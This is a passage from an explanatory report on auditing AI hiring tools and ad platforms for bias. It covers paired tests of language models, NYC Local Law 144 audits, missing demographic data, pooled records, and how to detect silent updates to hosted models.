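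The signals differed too. Keita and colleagues changed more than the name: the male versions used words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic". To separate the effects, they took 300 résumés and also tried the male name with the female wording and the reverse. These are the effects on salary when the model played the ordinary recruiter:

| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-coded wording | Both |
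|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the whole gap came from the wording. When the models played the senior expert, the name, title and pronouns had a significant effect only for Llama. An auditor who changed only names would have found less bias here, but changing everything at once doesn't show what the vendor needs to fix.

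Different signals of the same identity can shift a model's answers in opposite directions. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or a plain statement such as "User is a Black male", and measured how far each signal shifted the answers from those given with no signal. The shifts for Black and white users correlated at about 0.98 when race was signalled in the same way, but the shifts for users of the same race correlated at only 0.66 when it was signalled in different ways. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals produced more favourable answers for Black users and others produced less favourable ones.

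The wording of the job advertisement in the prompt can also affect the results. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language led some models to favour non-white candidates, while language about "cultural fit" led some to penalise them. An auditor who writes a neutral advertisement may miss both effects.

The design of the comparison also matters. When Vohra and Ravikiran had models rank four candidates at a time, the candidate listed first gained about 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any racial effect they measured in rankings. If the four candidates had identical records, the models ranked them equal every time, whether they differed in race or only in a hobby. When asked what such a request was for, the models usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. They almost never did so when the candidates' records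 also varied in quality, so Vohra and Ravikiran relied on requests with varied records and balanced the qualifications across groups over the whole set.

An auditor can easily lose that balance by accident. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions for a smaller run, the results appeared to shift against Black candidates by 0.32. But the Black candidates in that run had weaker applications, and with the applications held equal, the effect of the wording was about 0.01.

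An auditor can guard against some of these problems by using the employer's own prompt and advertisements and more than one signal of identity. The auditor can also plant a known bias in the results and check that the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted a disparity of 0.50 in their triage rankings and recovered 0.48. When they planted disparities of 0.10 or less, they could not distinguish the estimates from zero.

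### Face analysis

An auditor can easily change a name, but producing two photographs that differ only in skin colour is harder. *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, instead used a balanced set of real faces, those of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Three commercial programs classified each face as male or female. They misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

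In a 2019 follow-up, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three vendors had sharply reduced their errors for darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% and 22% of them. Public criticism had evidently improved the products named in the first audit more than others in the industry. Later that year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested software for a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Many programs produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and Black faces as for white ones.

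### Purchased advertisements and test accounts

In a paired audit of an advertising platform, the auditor buys two advertisements, runs them at the same time with the same budget and target audience, and compares who sees them. Both advertisements compete for the same users under the same conditions, so a difference in their audiences comes from how the platform's algorithm treats them.

A platform accused of bias in delivering job advertisements could reply that it was only matching people to jobs they were qualified for. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) tests this explanation by pairing advertisements for jobs that have similar requirements but workforces with different gender mixes, such as delivery drivers for the pizza chain Domino's and for the grocery service Instacart. If the algorithm shows one advertisement mostly to men and the other mostly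 to women, qualifications can't explain the difference.

The method can also test a remedy. In 2022 Meta settled a discrimination case with the US Justice Department by agreeing to change how it delivers housing advertisements. Its new system compares the people who see an advertisement with the people who could have seen it. The variance is half the sum of the gaps between each group's shares of these two audiences. If men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience, weighted by how many advertisements they see, but men receive 40% of an advertisement's views and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. For advertisements with at least 1,000 views, Meta must keep the variance to 10% or less in 91.7% of cases for gender and 81.0% for estimated race.

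Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, bought each advertisement twice, once with the new system and once without it. The system reduced variance but also raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The settlement allows this because its target is based on views rather than the number of people reached. Meta could meet the target by showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same few women, or by showing it to fewer men.

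The official reviewer would not have found the extra cost. Meta pays the reviewer, subject to the Justice Department's consent, and supplies totals for each advertisement. The reviewer uses these totals to recalculate the variance. According to Imana and colleagues, the reviewer receives no cost data, runs no test advertisements and has little means of checking Meta's totals. The researchers found the extra cost using only the access that any advertiser has.

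An auditor can check a system from the user's side by opening several test accounts that differ in one respect, such as the stated sex. The auditor has them perform the same actions at the same times and records which jobs or prices each account is shown. Some accounts should be exact duplicates, because even identical users can be shown different results.

Many platforms' terms of service forbid invented accounts and automated data collection, and a platform that notices a test can block the accounts before the test ends. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements with data from volunteers. The legal risk in the US eased somewhat in 2020, in a case brought by researchers who wanted to test job sites with invented profiles. A federal court ruled that breaking a website's terms of service does not by itself violate the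 main US computer crime law. Kline and colleagues note that the legal standing of organisations that test employers with invented applicants is unresolved. A hired auditor can avoid most of these problems by getting permission in the contract, although the auditee then knows that a test is coming.

### Everyday decisions by AI agents

Most of these audits look at hiring, housing or other areas that the law already regulates. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of activities. The researchers started with the 465 daily activities in the American Time Use Survey and removed those that were unsuitable or too vague. They paired 268 of the rest separately with race, gender identity and political ideology, which gave 804 combinations to test.

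For each combination, GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario with two reasonable choices, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The researchers then had the model act as 20 invented people from each group and compared the groups' choices. If the gap was small, they discarded the scenario and let the model try again, up to three times. They kept scenarios where the difference was significant at the 5% level. Two researchers then removed scenarios that hinted at the group under test, leaving 506 cases across all 17 of the survey's categories.

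Only 25% of the "very conservative" characters completed the census online, while every character in the other ideological groups did. Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as an online form, 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian characters. In nearly half the cases, all 20 characters in at least one group made the same choice.

The figure of 506 does not show how common bias is, because the researchers were looking for it and could try each combination four times. Even with no real differences, four attempts at the 5% level could produce a false case in up to 19% of combinations, or about 150 of the 804. But chance can't explain most of the cases. In a rerun of 306 of them on two other models, the order of the groups was the same in more than 92%. It is harder to tell where the gaps come from, because a language model also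 wrote the characters for each group, including their backgrounds and preferences, and may have introduced some stereotypes before any character made a choice. The researchers also told the model who each character was, whereas a real assistant might have to guess.

The researchers then showed pairs of the 306 cases to 500 US adults, who made 8,010 choices about which case more deserved review. Individual participants barely agreed, choosing the same case 52.9% of the time when they saw the same pair. As a group, they prioritized high-stakes decisions and cases in which a whole group acted alike. For race and gender, the size of the gap had little influence on their choices. Some participants dismissed a gap because it matched a stereotype they believed. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell, and one participant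 objected while another found it realistic. An auditor could use a crowd like this to find cases worth checking, but shouldn't let it decide which ones are harmless.

### What a gap between matched inputs proves

A name can signal social class as well as race. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) asked 11,530 people in the US about 1,000 names. Respondents thought that people with typically Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes. Telling respondents the person's education did not remove the perceived class gap between Black and white names, although an Ivy League degree made it much smaller. In *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, Butler and Homola defend using such names, citing an audit with many names in which class signals did not appear to drive the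 responses.

This objection affects the explanation more than the finding. If the tool scores Lakisha below Emily because it associates the name with poverty, Lakisha still loses the interview, and most people with her name are Black. But an auditor who reports an effect of race alone claims too much. Using names with a range of class associations would help separate the effects of race and class.

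The names may also be unlike those of most applicants. Gaddis (2017) notes that most Black parents do not choose distinctively Black first names, so a test that uses such names may overstate how often the tool can detect race. It can also understate the problem, because models pick up other signals. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added a college affiliation, and models still became biased when the college was historically Black, such as Morehouse.

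Invented applications have a similar weakness. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic profiles in each field, so an auditor can learn little about unusual careers from their thousands of requests. If the employer shares real applications, the auditor can change the signal in those instead. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, describes a tool that does this by querying the system twice per decision, once with the original record and once with the protected attributes changed, and flags every decision that flips.

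A larger gap in the evidence is that all the language-model experiments above tested models with prompts the researchers had written, rather than testing vendors' products. A vendor's tool may use the same model with a different prompt, remove names first or combine the model's score with other rules, and a recruiter may then ignore the result. Karvonen and Marks produced 12-point gaps by adding ordinary company details, which suggests that these differences matter a great deal. A test of GPT-5.6 therefore gives almost no assurance about a hiring product built on it, so the auditor has to send the pairs through the product itself.

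The argument for paired tests is that they isolate a cause better than any other outside evidence. Cen and Alur argue that an auditor can definitively attribute the results of controlled queries to the system, whereas other kinds of access give less conclusive evidence. If the employer's records show a lower selection rate for women, the vendor can say that the women had less experience, but it can't say that about Claire Price, whose experience is identical to Daniel's. The argument holds only for the product, the signal and the kinds of application that the auditor tested.

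A matched test that finds nothing is less reassuring, because a tool that ignores names can still reward traits that fewer women have. Barach found this in census data, using an income above $50,000 as a proxy for an interview invitation. Correcting the decisions that flipped raised the impact ratio substantially but left it below the legal threshold, because features the tool treated as merit, including education and weekly hours, were correlated with the protected groups.

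## Records of real decisions and the bias audits based on them

A hiring tool that ignores names can still advance fewer women than men, and an auditor needs records of real applicants to find out whether it does. New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of many hiring tools, based mainly on such records. Researchers have reviewed the published results, and two larger studies of hiring records from 2026 found gaps that such an audit can miss.

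### What Local Law 144 requires

Under New York City law, an employer or employment agency may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job in the city unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The city has enforced this since July 2023. According to official guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the auditor must at least calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. US employers use seven categories of race and ethnicity in their reports to the federal government, so a full audit contains up to 23 ratios: 2 for sex, 7 for race or ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations.

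The auditor compares selection rates for a tool that advances or rejects people, and scoring rates for a tool that gives scores. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median for the whole sample. The employer's actual cut-off can be far from that median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for the warehouse job and the median score is 55. If 52 men and 48 women score above it, the impact ratio is 0.92. But if the employer invites only people who score 70 or more, and 30 men and 20 women do, the ratio for invitations is 0.67. The law does not require anyone to calculate this second ratio. Filippi and colleagues found that some ratios crossed 0.8 when they switched between a company's own cut-off and the median.

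The employer must publish a summary with the rates, the ratios, the source of the data and the number of applicants whose group is unknown. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit produces a ratio of 0.3 may keep using the tool as long as it publishes the figure, although other discrimination laws still apply.

The auditor does not have to look at age, disability or pregnancy, and may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law does not require anyone to check whether the tool picks good workers or what recruiters do with its output. It also exempts tools that search a résumé bank for people who have not applied for a specific job.

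Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer that gives the score the same weight as several other factors can therefore conclude that it needs no audit.

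### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. The city had no public register, so they spent hundreds of hours searching employers' and auditors' websites. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, counting each tool's results for one type of job as a separate audit. Some employers had posted each new report at the same web address, which erased the previous one.

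Of the 44 reports, 75% used "historical data", the law's term for decision records, and 16% used test data. The researchers could not identify the source for the other 9%. The city allows test data when there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, but it has not defined that phrase or specified what test data should look like. In one case, a random number generator produced the invented applicants' scores. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Such figures do not measure how the tool treats real applicants.

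Historical data has a different weakness, because auditors may pool records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some records or is using the tool for the first time, and the jobs do not have to be similar. A warehouse with 50 applicants could therefore publish ratios based almost entirely on records from a bank's graduate scheme. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Several companies, including JetBlue, Pfizer and Burlington, posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue in which some results appeared to come from the same analysis.

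In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from sex alone. The percentage of audits with a low ratio depends heavily on how many ratios each audit contains. In an earlier study of 13 reports, Lucas Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the individual ratios exceeded 0.8. If an audit contained 20 ratios, each with an independent 4% chance of falling below the threshold, it would have a 56% chance of containing at least one that did. Many of the groups are also small, so some low ratios probably reflect chance.

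Auditors did not all calculate the ratio in the same way. Under the law's definition, no ratio can exceed 1, because each group is compared with the group that has the highest selection rate, yet 54% of the audits included a ratio above 1. In one of these audits, the auditor seems to have chosen the comparison group only from groups above the 2% limit, so a smaller group with a higher selection rate had a ratio above 1. For two tools that detect cheating, "selection" meant being flagged, so a high selection rate was bad for applicants.

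The reports are also a poor basis for comparison over time. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, and some of those successors appeared to reuse records from the same period. The law requires employers to state when they first used the tool, but the researchers could not find this date for 86% of the audits. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where demographic data was missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

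The city's own checks were weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law over its first two years. City officials had found one problem in the posted audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. According to DLA Piper, the city officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the public hotline never reached the right department.

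The gap between 1 and 17 is striking because both teams were reading public documents. A careful reader can notice that a report is out of date or lacks a required ratio, but a wrong selection rate is much harder to catch without records to recalculate it from. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and says it will interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the agency has also gained staff, money and a research division under a new commissioner. The firm expects tougher enforcement and lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's early priorities.

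### When applicants' race or sex is unknown

Job applicants do not have to state their race or sex, and many don't. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked this information for at least some applicants. In several audits, applicants whose race or sex was unknown far outnumbered the rest. The law requires auditors to report the number of these applicants and leave them out of the ratios.

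An auditor can work out how much applicants who did not state their group could change the published ratio. Suppose the tool selected 50 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and another 40 applicants did not state their group. The most selected group has a selection rate of 55%, so the published ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.55, or 0.91.

If k of the 40 belong to the group and the tool selected j of those k, the group's true selection rate is (50 + j) ÷ (100 + k). This is lowest if all 40 belong to the group and the tool rejected every one of them. It is highest if all 40 belong to the group and the tool selected every one. For a group with n known members, of whom the tool selected s, and x applicants of unknown group, the limits are

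s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

In the example, the group's selection rate could be as low as 50 ÷ 140, or 35.7%, or as high as 90 ÷ 140, or 64.3%. Dividing both by 55% gives an impact ratio between 0.65 and 1.17. At the upper end, this group would have the higher selection rate, and the other group's impact ratio would be 0.86. The calculation keeps the other group's rate at 55%, although some of the 40 could belong to that group.

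When the researchers applied these limits to the published audits that gave the necessary numbers, 70% of the ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. The audits often had so few applicants known to be Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, or American Indian or Alaska Native, that a handful of applicants of unknown race or ethnicity made the ratios for those groups meaningless.

Applicants who withheld their race are unlikely to all belong to one group, so the researchers also tried a milder assumption, that these applicants have the same racial make-up as the known ones. If the group in the example makes up a third of known applicants, then about 13 of the 40 belong to it, and the ratio lies between 0.80 and 1.01. Under this assumption, the share of published ratios with a lower limit below 0.8 fell from 70% to 28%. The 28% isn't a best estimate either, because people who withhold their race may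 differ from those who state it. After reviewing earlier research, Gerchick and colleagues doubted that the two sets of applicants have the same make-up. Both percentages count every ratio that could be below 0.8, including those that may actually be higher.

The auditor can narrow the range without assuming anything about race. An employer that doesn't know the race of those 40 applicants normally still knows what the tool decided about them. Suppose it selected 20 and rejected 20. The group's selection rate is lowest if all 20 rejected applicants and none of the 20 selected belong to it, which gives 50 ÷ 120. It is highest if the reverse is true, which gives 70 ÷ 120. The ratio now lies between 0.76 and 1.06. Local Law 144 does not require auditors to publish the selection rate of applicants whose group is unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws should. Publishing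 it would take almost no extra work, since the records already contain the decisions.

### Inferring race from names and addresses

Another option is to estimate the missing information. The usual US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on the racial make-up of people with each common surname with figures on where people of each race live. It assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated. Then

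P(race | surname, area) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are white, 30% are Black and 10% belong to other groups. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 1 in every 10,000 white people in the country, 6 in every 10,000 Black people and 2 in every 10,000 others. Multiplying each group's surname share by its neighbourhood figure gives 0.6, 1.8 and 0.2, which add up to 2.6. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 1.8 ÷ 2.6, or 69%, compared with 30% from the surname alone. US regulators have used this method to check car loans, because lenders generally may not ask those borrowers about their race. An auditor would use first names in a similar way to estimate sex.

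If the auditor assigns each applicant to the most likely group, this person counts as Black, and about three in ten such assignments are wrong. These errors distort the result even when they are unrelated to the tool's decisions. For example, if 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants have selection rates of 38% and 50%, the ratio is 0.76. If the method puts a random fifth of each group in the other one, the apparent rates are 40.4% and 47.6%, and the ratio rises to 0.85, so the tool seems to pass the four-fifths rule.

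Errors can also exaggerate a gap. Many Black and white Americans share surnames, so the method relies heavily on the address and tends to count Black people in mostly white neighbourhoods as white. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 Black applicants live in such neighbourhoods and the tool selects 50% of them, perhaps because they went to better-funded schools, but only 35% of the other 800. The true rate for Black applicants is still 38%. If the method counts those 200 as white, the apparent rates are 35% and 50%, and the ratio falls to 0.70. The auditor cannot tell whether the errors shrink or exaggerate the gap overall without knowing the race of some applicants.

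Instead of assigning an applicant a single race, an auditor can use weights based on surname and neighbourhood, such as 0.69 Black and 0.23 white. This gives everyone with the same surname and neighbourhood the same weights, so the estimate misses any gap between Black and white neighbours who share a surname.

Local Law 144 audits may not use any of these methods. The guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection gives a narrow reason. An audit must use historical data, meaning data collected while the employer was using the tool, so a guess added later does not qualify. Better arguments for the ban include the errors above and some applicants' choice not to state their race. But an employer without enough demographic data must turn to other employers' records or to test data, for which the city has set no standards. An estimate with a known margin of error would usually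 be better evidence than scores from a random number generator. Where the auditor can't use estimates, they can still report the limits on the ratio, which show how much is unknown.

### How pooling hid gaps at individual employers

Complete demographic data would not solve the problem of pooling. The best evidence on this comes from pymetrics, a company whose online games employers used to screen applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company could remove confidential information from the study beforehand but could not block publication.

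Applicants played 12 or 16 games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of processing. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the client's current employees in a role from random people in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, the models recommended 58% of applicants for a position. The researchers treat the rest as rejected, because employers with thousands of applicants were unlikely to look at them.

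They counted a position as having adverse impact against a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions. They tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Ratio to white rate | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
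|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

When applications to all positions are pooled, every group passes the four-fifths rule comfortably, and researchers from pymetrics had reported the same result from their own analysis. But 39,986 of Black applicants' applications (25.87%) went to positions with adverse impact against Black applicants. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of these applications would have led to a recommendation. For Asian applicants the figure is 29,320.

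Pooling hides such gaps mainly by diluting them. Suppose a warehouse model recommends 60% of 200 white applicants and 40% of 200 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67. An office model recommends 55% of 800 applicants from each group. Together, the models recommend 56% of white applicants and 52% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.93. The warehouse model's rejections still stand, but 80% of the pooled applicants are the office model's. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a vendor that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, but could still recommend men and women at equal rates overall.

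Grouping positions into broad occupations did not reveal the problem. The average ratios stayed above 0.8 for nearly every group, falling below it only in architecture and engineering, where they were 0.79 for Asian applicants and 0.65 for Black applicants. The researchers therefore want auditors to test each position separately. They note that New York's official example seems to combine records from several employers in one calculation.

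Testing each position separately leaves small numbers, and the results for Black applicants cover only 772 of the 1,746 positions. The method also compares each group with whichever group did best in that position. When rates are noisy, the highest one tends to be inflated by chance, so some gaps will look larger than they are. This can't explain most of the 82 positions, though, because the same test found adverse impact against Hispanic applicants in only 6 positions, and almost as many of them as Black applicants stated their race.

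A larger uncertainty is that race was missing for about 60% of applicants, and the researchers had no names from which to infer it. In a position with the average 2,404 applications and the average share of missing data, about 86 applicants would be known to be Black and about 1,440 would be of unknown race. The selection rate of Black applicants could then be anywhere from 3% to 97%, a range too wide to be useful to an auditor. Not every position matched this average, since some employers did not let pymetrics ask about race. The researchers expect that they undercounted the people affected, and they probably did, because the totals leave out applicants of unknown race and untested positions. It is harder to say whether the ratios themselves are too high or too low.

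The records also made it possible to test whether the same people were rejected repeatedly. Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% for all four. If each model had rejected the average 42% of applicants independently of the others, the figure would have been about 3%. Applicants' game results stayed on file for 330 days and were used in every model that assessed them, and 42 models served more than one company. In the correspondence study by Kline and colleagues, by contrast, rejections by different employers were roughly independent. An auditor with only one employer's records would see each of these people once and would not know that other employers had also rejected them.

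None of this establishes that an employer broke the law. A test with adverse impact can be lawful if it is related to the job, and the researchers had no data on job performance or final hires. An earlier audit, which pymetrics had paid for, found that the company constrained seven models during training to avoid adverse impact. The study makes that finding less reassuring, because avoiding adverse impact in training evidently did not guarantee avoiding it among the people who later applied.

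### Gaps before the final result

An auditor who looks only at who got the job can miss a gap, even in records for a single employer. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined a whole hiring process at Barcelona Activa, a city agency that matches job seekers with employers. An analyst at the agency turns an employer's vacancy into search terms, enters them in a commercial platform called TalentClue, reviews the profiles it returns and sends a shortlist to the employer, who decides whom to hire. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022.

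Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. As an impact ratio, that is about 0.93. The rates at which candidates reached the shortlist were less even:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
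| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men for low-paid and part-time work but worse for other work. The agency also matched women with vacancies whose minimum salaries were on average €1,147 lower than those for men, and women's were lower within 15 of 20 sectors. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched with a vacancy but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, the shortlisting ratio was 0.77.

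Galdón-Clavell concludes that an audit of the kind New York requires would have found the system non-discriminatory. The comparison is not quite right, because Local Law 144 covers screening as well as final decisions, and an auditor who applied it to Barcelona would have had to look beyond hires. More seriously, the law would probably not apply at all, because Barcelona Activa's analysts search a bank of registered job seekers, and the law exempts that sort of tool.

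The near-equality in hires between men and women is weak evidence. The agency does not systematically record what happens after it sends a shortlist, so the hiring records are incomplete. Sex was missing from 24% of all records. The audit also could not compare men and women who were equally suited to a job, because it had no information about candidates' qualifications or experience. A matched test could distinguish between the possible explanations, but it would need access to the analysts' searches as well as the platform.

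Some results could come from the records rather than the selection process. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, yet the data contained none. The agency may have failed to reach them, analysts may have filtered them out, or someone may have removed them when preparing the dataset. Non-binary candidates reached the shortlist 3.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for men, but that 3.5% is only about ten of 285 people.

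The audit could not establish who or what caused the gaps. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters or keywords they used, or why they left a candidate off a shortlist. The platform's ranking method was a trade secret that even Barcelona Activa had not seen. An auditor with five years of decisions could therefore describe the outcome in detail but could not tell the agency whether to retrain its analysts or change its supplier.

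The results also depended on the year of the records. In 2017 the shortlisting rate was about 18% overall and 6.5 percentage points lower for women than for men. By 2022 it was about 9% overall, and the gap had shrunk to 1.3 points. With equal numbers of men and women, the impact ratio would have risen from roughly 0.7 to roughly 0.87, changing a fail to a pass under the four-fifths rule. The agency had no record of a retrained model or deliberate change that would explain the improvement. More candidates per vacancy could explain the lower overall rate, but the audit could not determine whether the process had become fairer or the mix of candidates and jobs had changed.

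## Detecting from outside that a model has changed

Barcelona Activa had no record of a software change that could explain why its shortlisting gap shrank. An auditor of a newer hiring tool can face the same uncertainty if the vendor does not run its own model. The tool may send each application to a language model hosted by a provider such as OpenAI or Google, which can alter or replace the model without asking the vendor. Audit findings describe the model in use on the day of the test, so they become outdated when the provider makes a significant change.

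### How an audit of a hosted model expires

In September 2025, Facchini (2026, *Auditing a Moving Target*) had four language models decide whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. The pitch was always the same, and the founders differed only in their university and in names that signalled gender and origin. A year later, providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn a third from the service used in the test. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated version name, so Facchini sent it the same 5,400 requests again.

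Founders from elite universities still received more money, but their advantage had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. An advantage of 0.30 for French names had disappeared. Taken together, the audit's nine effects differed significantly between the two years (p = 0.005), though no single effect did after a strict correction that treats the 36 founder names, rather than the 5,400 answers, as the sample. The overall pattern of bias had therefore probably changed, but it is less certain which effects had.

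Every model in the study favoured elite graduates, including the replacements for retired models, so the old audit was still a fair guide to what to look for, though a poor one to the size and form of the bias. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its 2026 successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more.

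New York's Local Law 144 lets an employer rely on an audit for a year. The providers that Facchini reviewed promise between zero and six months' notice before they change or retire a model.

### Why the model's name does not settle the question

Some model names are aliases that providers point at new versions. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that the name "deepseek-chat" had covered ten releases in nineteen months. A dated name is supposed to refer to one fixed version, but the provider can still change what surrounds the model, such as the standing instructions added to each request or the filters that block some answers. The provider can also quantize the model, which means storing its weights less precisely to save money.

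All nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's review offered versioned names, but only two published a list of the versions their aliases currently pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they reached was the one described in its safety evaluation. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash, a code computed from its files that changes if the files change. An auditor who notes the hash can request that exact version later, but must still trust Replicate to run it.

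A provider's contract may limit auditors' own testing. Six of the nine providers had terms that restricted benchmarking or that the provider could interpret as restricting it.

### Repeating a fixed benchmark

The most direct test is to ask the same questions on two dates and compare the answers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) did this with the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI offered these as separate versions, so the study measured the effects of a known update rather than detecting a hidden one. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The share of its programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%.

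In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the study showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not the loss of ability many readers thought it proved. The study's first version had tested the models only on numbers that were prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March model called almost all of them prime and the June model called almost all of them composite. Both models seemed to be guessing, and the March model's usual guess happened to be correct for the original questions.

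The figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from a later version of the study, in which half the numbers were composite, so the objection doesn't fully explain the drop. But Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, so more than half were probably even, while Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30. A model that recognised even numbers and otherwise guessed "prime" would do well on Chen and colleagues' composites and badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's. Chen and colleagues also found that the June model no longer wrote out its reasoning when told to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

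The result for programs has a simpler explanation. The June model had started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. With the marks removed, 70% of its programs passed the tests, compared with 52% in March. The model had become better at programming, but the marks would still have broken the system of an employer whose software accepts only code.

A total score can also hide changes that cancel out. GPT-4's accuracy on US medical exam questions fell by only about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. An auditor who resubmits test applications to a hiring tool should therefore compare each decision as well as the overall selection rate. If the applications come in matched pairs, the auditor can also see whether the gap between men and women has changed, which none of the cheaper methods below can measure.

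### Baselines and false alarms

A language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from several likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, because the provider's machines process each request alongside a changing mix of other requests, which slightly alters the arithmetic.

As in a paired test, the auditor has to measure how much an unchanged model's answers vary. Chen and colleagues found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed between the March and June versions. When they ran each version twice, 2.8% of answers differed between runs for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so chance explains only a small part of the 27%.

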